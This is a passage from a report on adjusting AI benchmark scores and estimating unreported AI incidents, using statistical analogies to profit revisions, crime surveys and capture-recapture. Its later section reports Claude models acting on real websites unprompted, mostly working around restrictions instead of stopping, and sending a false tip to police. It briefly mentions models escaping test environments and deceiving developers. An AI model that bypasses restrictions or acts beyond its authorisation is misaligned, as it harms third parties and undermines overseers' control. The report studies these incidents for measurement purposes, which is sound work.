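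### Less biased but less precise

If the errors in the four lines are independent, their margins combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

√(5² + 5² + 5² + 2²) = √79 ≈ 9.

The adjusted score is therefore 74, plus or minus 9, while the reported score was 86, plus or minus 5. The reported margin is narrower because it covers only chance variation from the choice of questions. The margin of 9 assumes that the errors in the corrections are independent. If the errors in the corrections for test conditions and contamination always moved together, the margin would be about 11.

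A fair comparison has to count bias as well as chance. The typical error of a figure is √(bias² + standard error²), where the standard error is the 95% margin divided by 1.96. If the corrections are right on average, the typical error is

- √(12² + 2.5²) ≈ 12 points for the reported score, and
- about 5 points for the adjusted score.

The adjusted score is much better here, but a correction can make a figure worse. Subtracting a correction reduces the expected squared error only if the true bias is larger than the correction's standard error. The agency does not know the true bias and has only an estimate of it. On average, the square of that estimate exceeds the square of the true bias by the square of the standard error. The rule is therefore to publish the adjusted score as the main figure if the total correction is at least √2 times its standard error, which is about 0.7 times its 95%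 margin.

Larkfield's corrections total 12 points with a margin of about 7, so they pass the threshold of about 5 points. If they had totalled 3 points with the same margin, the agency should have kept 86% as the main figure and printed the estimated corrections beside it. The rule should apply to the total because most corrections lower the score, and dropping each small one separately could leave a large bias.

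A figure that passes this test can still be too imprecise to rank models. Suppose a rival model has an adjusted score of 79, plus or minus 9. If the errors are independent, the margin on its 5-point lead is √(9² + 9²) ≈ 13 points, so the agency should not say which model is better.

Some errors affect many models at once, and the table should identify them. Suppose the 5-point margin for contamination combines 3 points of uncertainty about the average effect with 4 points for differences between models. In an average over 16 models, the 4 points shrink to 1, but the 3 points remain. But if the agency applied the same average correction to two models and then subtracted one score from the other, the shared error would cancel.

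### How BEA revises profits

BEA's profit releases give no margin of error, but readers can see how much BEA has revised earlier estimates. BEA describes most of the revision schedule in its methods handbook.

| Estimate | Timing | Main new information |
|---|---|---|
| First quarterly estimate | About 55 days after the quarter ends | Company reports and part of a Census Bureau survey |
| Revised quarterly estimate | About 85 days after the quarter ends | More complete survey results |
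| Annual update | Once a year | Preliminary tax data after about two years, final data after about three |
| Comprehensive update | About every five years | New definitions and methods as well as new data |

BEA skips the 55-day estimate for the fourth quarter because most companies end their financial year then and take longer to report. In the 2018 annual update, it used final tax data for 2015 and preliminary tax data for 2016, and extrapolated for 2017. A comprehensive update can change the profit figures even when no company's accounts have changed. In 2009, for example, BEA stopped counting property destroyed in major disasters as part of depreciation.

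In September 2025, BEA reported that profits had risen by $6.8 billion in the second quarter. This was $58.7 billion less than its previous estimate, which must have been $65.5 billion. BEA published the new figure with its annual update, for which it had reopened every quarter from the start of 2020.

The revision removed about 90% of the reported increase but equalled only about 1.5% of total profits, which had an annual rate of roughly $3.9 trillion. Similarly, a 2-point error in an AI score hardly matters to someone asking whether a model scores about 80%, but it could account for most of a 3-point improvement over the previous model.

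Revisions can also be small or upward. BEA (2025) first estimated that profits rose by $166.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. By April 2026, BEA had raised the estimate to $175.6 billion.

The figures for the late 1990s took much longer to correct. *Recent Revisions to Corporate Profits* (Himmelberg, Mahoney and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2004) found that the first estimates significantly overstated profits for 1998 to 2000. BEA's series had correctly excluded the capital gains of those years, but it was still too high.

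Stock options probably explain part of the error. The value of the options employees exercised rose from $69 billion in 1997 to $197 billion in 2000, according to the New York Fed's summary of the study. BEA counts this as a cost of employing people, and companies could deduct it on their tax returns, but they generally did not treat it as an expense in their reports to shareholders. BEA based its early estimates on extrapolations from these reports, so it missed much of the cost until the tax data arrived. Himmelberg and colleagues suggest that some firms had also inflated their reported profits.

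Early AI figures would have a similar weakness. If developers adopted a new scaffold that raised their reported scores, a correction averaged from older models would be too small until the agency had rerun some of the new models.

Errors in early figures can make other official forecasts less accurate. After corporate tax receipts had fallen short of the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for several years, *Explaining “Unexplained Weakness” in Corporate Income Tax Receipts* (Arnon, 2020) suggested that revised profit figures might explain the shortfall.

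### The correction of FrontierMath

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, which OpenAI helped to fund, a second review of randomly chosen problems suggested that about 1 in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores once people had checked the flags.

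It released the corrected benchmark on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page confirms that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems:

| | Corrected | Removed | Left in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest problems) | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 135 | 12 | 338 |

An ordinary margin of error would not have covered the jump in the estimated error rate from 5% to 42%. If reviewers had checked 100 random problems and found errors in five, the 95% margin would have been about 4 percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance in which problems were picked, but not for errors the reviewers missed.

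Epoch AI handled the revision well. It warned readers a month ahead, published a dated list of how many problems it had changed in each tier, and kept the old version available. Anyone who had cited an old score could find out that it came from a faulty version of the test.

### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, an article for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several figures had changed within hours and that some had changed again by the next day.

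| Figure | First version | Later on 3 September | When Fortune reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (hacking), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

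OpenAI told Fortune that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. It was considering returning the ExploitBench score to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning setting that customers could not buy. Some of the changes made Astra look better against its rivals, but others did not. On a health benchmark, two Anthropic models' scores rose by 1 to 2 points.

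The changes on FrontierMath Tier 4 amount to a few problems. The tier has 43 problems, two of which are public, so a test on the private ones has 41. Fable 5.1's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. With 34 correct, the 95% margin is about 12 percentage points either way, so chance alone could produce differences of this size. Astra's score, which stayed at 97.6%, corresponds to 40 correct answers.

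These changes are therefore weak evidence of manipulation, but readers should not have needed archived web pages to find them. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are common before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the test when they revise a score. OpenAI could have done this with a short, dated list like Epoch AI's.

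Test conditions changed the score more than any of the revisions did. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's figure for Astra rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the announcement. The benchmark's creator measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold but only 63% with its standard one. A reconciliation table would have shown that 37-point gap on its own line.

### Revising figures for models that are soon replaced

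Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol about three months after METR had evaluated the older model. On BEA's schedule, the final figure for Astra would arrive in about 2029, far too late for anyone choosing a model. An AI agency would have to work faster, perhaps on a schedule like this:

| Time after release | What the agency publishes |
|---|---|
| One week | The reported score minus the developer's average past correction |
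| One month | A rerun under standard conditions |
| Six months | Results from a matching test and an audit of the developer's logs |
| Every year | Revised figures for all models, including withdrawn ones |

Buyers would mostly use the first two figures, but the later ones would help them indirectly by showing how wrong the early figures tend to be. Suppose the agency's first figures for a developer's last ten models later fell by an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3. The agency could subtract 4 points from its first figure for the next model and give a margin of about 7 points. Auditing an obsolete model would therefore improve the estimate for a new one, provided the developer had not changed its habits.

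Late revisions are most useful for measuring trends, because the measured rate of progress depends on old models as much as on new ones. Errors can stay in a benchmark for years. In December 2026, two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder reported 63 wrong answer keys among 5,406 questions from MMLU, a benchmark released in 2020, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). A model that answered every one of those questions correctly would lose about 1.2 percentage points. An error of that size matters little for a model that scores 60%, but it could change the ranking of models that score close to 100%.

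More such revisions are likely. Epoch AI launched a programme of benchmark reviews in October 2026, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had rated one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed. Another four had too little published information for a verdict.

Some benchmark designers plan for revision from the start. Epoch AI has a newer benchmark of 68 mathematics problems, none of which had a known solution as of August 2026. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest.

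Dropping problems whose solutions have been published removes contamination but can be unfair to older models. Suppose one model solves 10 of a test's 68 problems and its solutions are published. A fair test of a later model has to leave out those 10, and the older model then scores zero on the remaining 58. The agency should therefore keep the original results beside the revised ones. Researchers also need the original figures to find out what people believed when they made a decision.

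If an answer key was wrong, the agency can revise a model's score by marking its old answers again, but only if it kept them. If the question itself was faulty, the model has to answer a corrected version, which is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model. The agency should therefore save every answer when it first tests a model, and ask developers to deposit their models' answers when they publish a score.

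## Counting AI incidents and estimating the ones not reported

Unlike the number of questions in a benchmark, the number of times AI systems caused harm last year is unknown. To adjust an incident count, an agency first has to find out what the existing counts contain, then estimate how many events are missing.

### How an event enters the databases

Most of the AI Incident Database's volunteers come across a news article about an AI failure and send it in for the editors to check. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions received by spring 2026. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to the *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2026), who compiles the database's quarterly summaries.

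The OECD's monitor relies on language models instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so.
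3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event matches any of the ten most similar entries.

On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed a total of about 19,533 incidents and hazards. Hazards made up 37% of the entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in the spring.

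The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a third source. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model labels each of these records, 1,600 as of November, by cause, type of risk and severity.

Severity labels would let an agency give a death more weight than a fake advertisement, but people disagree about them. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The best model matched the reviewers' low level of agreement, but the researchers had refined its instructions on the same ten incidents.

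### Warnings, duplicates and old events

Some of the hazards the OECD lists are only opinions about the future. Its entries for 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a worldwide collapse in asset prices, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, the OECD monitor listed two hazards, one for the call and one for the companies' commitment to it. Readers who want to know about harm can use the website's filter to exclude hazards.

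Duplicates are harder to remove. A breach of Canadian government networks has its own entry on 1 December and also appears in a second entry, together with a British test in which a model broke into a simulated network. The monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or a long feature months later can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had contributed to self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 and eight for 2024. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three separate cases remained for 2025 and one for 2024.

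The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its growth partly reflects what its editors choose to research. It added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. This 36% rise is weak evidence of an increase in harm. Atherton had been searching news from the Balkans for incidents the database had missed, and at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Of the first 50 incidents in the later batch, only 14 are dated within those three months, and one is dated 2020.

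Earlier totals can change too. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's figures for past years are still being updated. The OECD changed its whole method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. Its total fell from about 17,629 on 15 September 2026 to about 17,048 three days later. The relabelling could explain the drop, but the OECD gives no reason on its monitor.

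Definitions also differ between databases and between reviewers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found three well-known cases that may or may not count as AI incidents, depending on the definition, and recommended regularly auditing the databases for misclassified entries.

All these faults concern events that somebody noticed. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before an event appears in a database: somebody detects the harm, recognises AI as a cause, records the event and passes the record on, then the database's maintainers find the record and judge it to be within scope. If 70% of the events reaching each step passed it, the database would contain 0.7⁶, or about 12%, of the total. Sudden and dramatic harm to an English speaker is likely to pass every step, but harm may go undetected when a credit-scoring model disadvantages certain postcodes in a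 country with little press coverage.

### Correcting for delay and attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes two corrections that need no new reports. The first adjusts for incidents that are recorded late. If, in the past, 40% of a quarter's incidents entered the database by the end of that quarter, a first count of 40 implies an eventual count of about 100. This works only while the editors' habits stay the same, so a project like the Balkan search would make the estimate unreliable. The correction also doesn't account for incidents that never reach the database.

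The second correction uses Google searches to measure public attention, so that a rise in interest in AI is not mistaken for a rise in harm. But serious incidents also make people search, so an agency that removed the whole effect of attention could also remove some of the actual harm from its statistics.

The OECD's monitor makes a similar adjustment by showing incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen even though their number has risen. A falling share does not show that AI has become safer. If incidents rose by half while AI news doubled because companies were launching more products, the share would fall by a quarter. Shares are more useful for comparing subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks which of them are gaining or losing coverage relative to the others.

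### A common form with an optional date

Governments could get better data by asking everyone the same questions. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's proposed form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems and kept 29. Seven of these are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, the severity, the type of harm, supporting material and details of the person reporting.

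The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional on the form. This makes the form easier to fill in, but an agency can't assign an undated incident to a year, and it will struggle to tell whether two reports without a place or product name describe the same event. The form also has no question about how much people used the system. The closest question, also optional, is whether deployment was a pilot project, narrow, broad or widespread. National authorities may make more questions compulsory, and for statistical purposes they should start with the date, country and system.

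### What the law requires companies to report

Most public incident data are voluntary. Three laws create duties to report, two of them covering only the most advanced models.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems in sensitive uses such as hiring | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Uncertain |
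| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | No, starts in January 2027 |

The EU AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues complain that this definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases to December 2027. If they were postponed, the second duty would apply to few systems.

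**SB 53** is much narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over it when somebody dies or is injured as a result, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The **RAISE Act** is similar in scope.

Neither the EU nor California has to publish individual reports. California's emergency services office will publish anonymised totals once a year from 2027. Some EU reports go to national authorities and others to the Commission's AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to combine them. A statistical agency would therefore need a legal right to see the reports held by each of these bodies. Even then, its count would be fairly complete only for very grave events at a few companies, and those events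 are the least likely to occur often enough for statistics.

### Victim surveys and police records

Police records miss most crime. In the US National Crime Victimization Survey, interviewers ask a large random sample of people what crimes they have suffered and whether anyone told the police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2022* estimated that the police had heard about roughly two in five violent crimes and a third of property crimes.

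The share of crimes that people report can also change, so the survey and police records sometimes show crime moving in opposite directions. In 2022 the survey's rate of violent crime rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people, while violent crime in police records fell by about 2%. The two sources cover somewhat different offences, which may explain part of the difference.

The same method could work for common AI harms such as fraud. If 100 people in a survey said they had lost money to a scammer using a cloned voice, and 20 of them had told the police, an agency could multiply the police figure by five. But many victims cannot tell whether a voice was synthetic, so some will never suspect AI and others will blame it when the caller was a human impersonator.

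Mistaken answers distort a survey's estimate more when the harm is rare. Suppose 20 people in a sample of 10,000 really were victims, and one in 200 of the rest wrongly says yes. That adds about 50 false cases, so the estimate is about three and a half times the true number. Surveyors also can't interview victims who died.

### Undercounted injuries at work

US employers keep records of workplace injuries, and a national survey collects the figures from a sample of employers. Employers have some reason to leave injuries out, since a bad record can raise their insurance costs and attract inspectors. Injured workers may not report their injuries for fear of losing their jobs.

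In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman and colleagues (2006) matched the survey's Michigan cases one by one against other records, including workers' compensation claims. The national system had missed 61% of the cases they found, and up to 68% once they allowed for cases that appeared in none of the records.

An AI agency could similarly compare the incidents a company reports with its customer complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits. It could do this for a random sample of companies and scale up the result, as BEA does with tax audits. This method would detect only harm that left a record, so it would work better for a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund than for one that gave bad advice nobody questioned.

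### Estimating from overlapping lists

Rosenman and colleagues got their higher figure with a method that biologists developed to count fish and other wild animals. The method uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many cases appear on none of them.

Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 30 appear on both. List A therefore contains 30 of the 150 incidents on list B, or 20%. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A also contains about 20% of the total, which must then be

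200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different incidents, so if the total is about 1,000, about 680 are missing from both. Because only 30 incidents appear on both lists, the 95% range for the total is roughly 700 to 1,300 from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. News-based lists break this assumption because dramatic incidents are more likely to appear on both. In the example below, the true total is 2,000 incidents, 200 prominent and 1,800 obscure.

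| | Prominent | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| On list A | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| On list B | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| On both | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 1,000, which is half the true number. Most of the overlap comes from the prominent incidents, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately and adding the results gives the right answer, 200 + 1,800 = 2,000. An agency could do the same with groups such as English and non-English cases, or deaths and financial losses. The estimate would still leave out any kind of incident that has no chance of reaching either list.

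The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources, so an estimate from their overlap would be too low. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker would be worse, because all 1,600 of the tracker's records come from that database. The formula would give 1,600 × 1,600 / 1,600 = 1,600, implying that the two lists had missed no incidents.

Lists can also overlap too little, for example when one covers mainly Spanish news and the other mainly English, and the estimate is then too high. Poor matching and duplicates also inflate the estimate. If the agency recognised only 20 of the 30 shared incidents, it would estimate 1,500 instead of 1,000. If 50 of the 150 entries on list B were repeats of incidents absent from list A, the correct estimate would be 667, not 1,000.

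With more lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly some of them depend on each other, but the estimated total can still vary greatly with the method. In 2003, statisticians working for Peru's truth commission used several lists containing about 24,000 victims to estimate that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared in the country's internal conflict. The economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the data in 2019 and estimated about 48,000.

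The most useful second list of AI incidents would come from a source other than the news, such as insurance claims or complaints to regulators. Until one exists, an agency could carefully match the incidents across existing lists and publish the overlap estimate as a probable minimum, but not as a correction to the count.

### Dividing by exposure

Even a complete count would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Road safety statistics deal with this by dividing deaths by distance, and US figures give deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. AI has no obvious equivalent of the mile. In this invented example, incidents rise by half in a year:

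| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 150 | – |
| Users | 100 million | 150 million | None |
| Requests | 10 billion | 30 billion | −50% |
| Hours of agent work | 10 million | 100 million | −85% |

The right measure depends on how the harm comes about. The number of **users** suits harms that build up over a long relationship with a chatbot, but it does not show how much time each user spends with the chatbot. The number of **requests** suits errors that can occur in any answer, such as a false legal citation, but it is a poor measure for agents because a single request can start a day of work. **Hours of agent work** are a better measure for agents, although an agent that can only read files is much less dangerous than one that can delete them, and a faster model takes more actions in an hour. Counting actions that change something outside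 the model's own workspace would be better still.

None of the three works when a harm falls on someone other than the user. A person whose face appears in a fake video may never have used AI. The agency then has to divide by the population at risk, which gives victims per million people but does not show whether the tools have become more harmful.

Mengesha and colleagues worked through one case in detail. They asked in how many US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm the system had encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so they built an estimate:

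1. They estimated weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users who, according to OpenAI, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. They multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's own tests, which fell from about 60% to 8% over the two years.

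| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

The number of harmful conversations rose, even though a smaller share of all conversations were harmful. People planning crisis services need the number, while people judging the companies' safeguards need the share.

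The estimated levels are doubtful, because OpenAI's tests used deliberately challenging conversations and the share of bad replies in ordinary ones was probably lower. All the figures are also based on ChatGPT, although its share of users was falling and most of the best-known deaths involve teenagers, many of whom prefer other services. The trend is more reliable, because an error that stays the same in both years cancels out. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for an error of up to a factor of 2 in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, there was a 59% chance that exposure had grown while the rate of harm had fallen. There was about a 10% chance that both had risen, and the remaining cases were inconclusive.

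### More harm or better detection

A count of incidents can also rise because someone started looking for them. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without anyone intending it to. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

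In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police criticised the two months it took to detect and report the case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police had a record of the tip from the start, but it did not show that an AI had sent it. If Anthropic had not run a search, no database would have included the case. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since nobody was hurt.

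A chart by date of publication would show these cases as a jump in October. An agency should use the dates of the events and ask how thoroughly anyone had searched earlier periods. A company that reviews its logs will look more dangerous than one that never checks. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, so a later fall in such cases would partly reflect the models' reduced access to the internet.

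The agency can measure a detection effect by running the old and new searches on the same logs. Suppose a company's old search found 12 unintended actions in one quarter, and its new search finds 40 in the next. The raw count has more than tripled. If the old search finds only 15 of those 40, the new one detects about 2.7 times as many. The new search would therefore have found about 12 × 40 / 15 = 32 in the earlier quarter, so the adjusted increase is from 32 to 40, or 25%. If the company has kept the earlier quarter's logs, it can run the new search on them directly instead of estimating.

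By mid-November 2026, public registers had recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The number of exploited flaws seems to have roughly doubled along with the total, so the stable share does not prove that only detection has changed. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers exploited, while fewer than 50,000 include under 700. If AI had merely uncovered flaws that no attacker would use, the number exploited would have stayed the same and the share would have fallen by about half.

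That still does not mean the damage doubled. Security firms may have become better at noticing attacks, and one exploited flaw can affect a single company or thousands. Attackers may also not have used many of the newest flaws yet, in which case the final share for 2026 will be higher. To measure harm, an agency would need to know how many organisations were attacked and how much the attacks cost them.

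### Which incidents can support a rate

A rate needs a reasonably complete count and a measure of exposure that fits the harm. Few types of AI incident have both.

| Type of incident | What an agency could publish now |
|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | A rate per mile |
| Harmful chatbot replies about self-harm | A rough trend in the rate, with a wide margin |
| Voice-cloning fraud | A count, or a survey estimate per million people |
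| Deepfake scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks | A count |
| False citations in court documents | A count |
| Unintended actions by AI agents | A count for each company, with a note on how it searched |

Robotaxis have the best incident data because US regulators require crash reports and some operators publish their mileage. Mileage matters because crashes tend to increase with distance driven. Mengesha and colleagues cite announcements by Waymo of 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and over 200 million in February 2026, so the company drove as far in about seven months as in all the years before. A doubling of crashes over that time would not have meant that its driving had got worse.

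For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether the rate was rising or falling, because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failures go unreported. For false citations, courts know how many documents they receive but not how many lawyers used AI to write them. It could be possible to calculate a rate for agent incidents fairly soon, since developers already log what their agents do.

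An agency should not publish an estimate when the evidence is too thin. Mengesha and colleagues withhold an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and they treat this as a finding because it shows which data need to be collected.

Counts and rates are poor measures of the risk of rare catastrophes, because both are zero until the first one happens, and a zero gives little information about how likely one is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, cites two early estimates of how often nuclear reactors would have a serious accident. Insurers estimated about one every 400 years of reactor operation, and a government report estimated one every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

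Early operating experience could not have shown which estimate was right. The chance of 400 reactor-years passing without a serious accident was about 37% if the insurers were right and 98% if the government report was right. Statisticians would need about 60,000 accident-free reactor-years to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 20,000. Past experience is even less informative for AI, because last year's safe use involved weaker models with fewer powers.

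Ordinary incidents can also distract from the larger risk. Suppose AI causes 100 deaths a year in separate incidents and also has a one in 1,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. The catastrophe accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the incidents in the database. A safety measure that halved its probability would leave the incident count unchanged.

Near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment or a safeguard failing without harm, offer some evidence, and an agency could count them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines how nine safety-critical industries report incidents, and includes near-miss reporting among the practices it considers for AI. The agency should publish these counts separately and not convert them into a probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows how many near misses precede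 one.

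## Who could maintain the statistics

An agency that corrected AI scores and incident counts would need to be able to read developers' test logs, run their models and keep its own test questions secret. No existing body can do all of this, though several can do part of it.

### What the job requires

| Requirement | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Power to obtain results | To find tests and incidents that developers did not publish |
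| Legal confidentiality | Test logs contain trade secrets |
| Technical staff | To rerun models and check the records for cheating |
| Custody of secret questions | To measure contamination with a matching test |
| Random audits | To scale up from a few releases to all of them |
| Independence from developers and ministers | Some corrections will displease powerful people |
| A published method | So that readers can check the subtraction |

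Secret questions and a published method may seem to conflict. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of AI testing, separate openness about questions from openness about procedures. In their model, a benchmark's validity next year is

B′ = (1 − δ)B + A,

where B is its validity now, δ is the share lost as models improve and questions leak, and A is what the maintainer adds with new questions. Publishing the live questions raises δ. Publishing the rules for writing, checking and retiring them raises A, because outsiders can then hold the maintainer to account. The model assumes both effects and does not test them, but the advice is sensible. An agency could publish everything except the questions still in use.

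### Confidentiality law and named models

The main US law is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and renewed in 2018. An agency that collects data under a CIPSEA pledge may use them only for statistics. It may not hand a company's answers to a regulator or prosecutor without the company's consent. An employee who knowingly leaks them faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

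CIPSEA does not require anyone to answer a survey, so an agency needs a separate law to make answering mandatory. BEA has one for its surveys of international investment and trade in services, and a provision of the tax code gives it access to tax data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures US employment and prices, relies mostly on firms to answer voluntarily.

These rules suit totals over thousands of firms, but AI scores belong to named models. If an agency used a developer's confidential logs to correct one model's score, the published correction would reveal something about the logs. Averages over a few developers have the same problem. If the agency audited two developers and reported that they overstate their scores by 3 points on average, a developer that knew it overstated its own by 1 point could work out that its rival overstated by 5.

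The agency could avoid this by using only its own reruns and matching tests to correct the figures for named models, and using the logs only for totals covering many developers. Otherwise it would need the developers' consent or a new law.

Under the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, agencies should likewise use individual data only for statistics. They should choose methods on professional grounds, explain them publicly and give everyone equal access to the results. They may also comment when people misuse their figures, which would be useful when a developer quotes only the more flattering of two adjusted scores. The principles are not legally binding.

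### Government candidates

**BEA and BLS** have the best legal protection for data and long experience of revising figures in public. BLS also surveys employers about workplace injuries, so it knows how to count events that companies would rather not report. Neither bureau publishes a measure of AI capability. In 2025, Congress gave roughly $700 million to BLS and $125 million to BEA. Their staff are mostly economists and statisticians, and they lack the engineers and computing budget to rerun frontier models.

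**CAISI** has shown that it can do the technical work. In 2024 its forerunner, US AISI, worked with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the methods and findings on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. CAISI needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. It has also been unstable. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited reports that Chris Fall would become its director, but by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

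**The UK AI Security Institute** still publishes reports, including one in July on cheating. Developers also give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. It is part of a government department, which funds it, so ministers control its budget and priorities, whereas the UK Statistics Authority reports to Parliament.

**The OECD** publishes the incident monitor and trial indicators of AI capability, with funding from its member countries. It has no right to see developers' results and does not run frontier models. It has relevant experience from PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, which keeps some questions secret so it can reuse them to link one round to the next. Outside contractors do much of the technical work on PISA and could do the same for the AI statistics.

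### Private and nonprofit candidates

**Epoch AI** publishes the best-known capability index and the data behind it. Philanthropic grants provide most of its funding, but developers have paid for some of its work. For example, Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study of developers' possible bias. Nothing suggests that this changed the result, and others can reanalyse the data, but an official statistic should not depend on developers' money.

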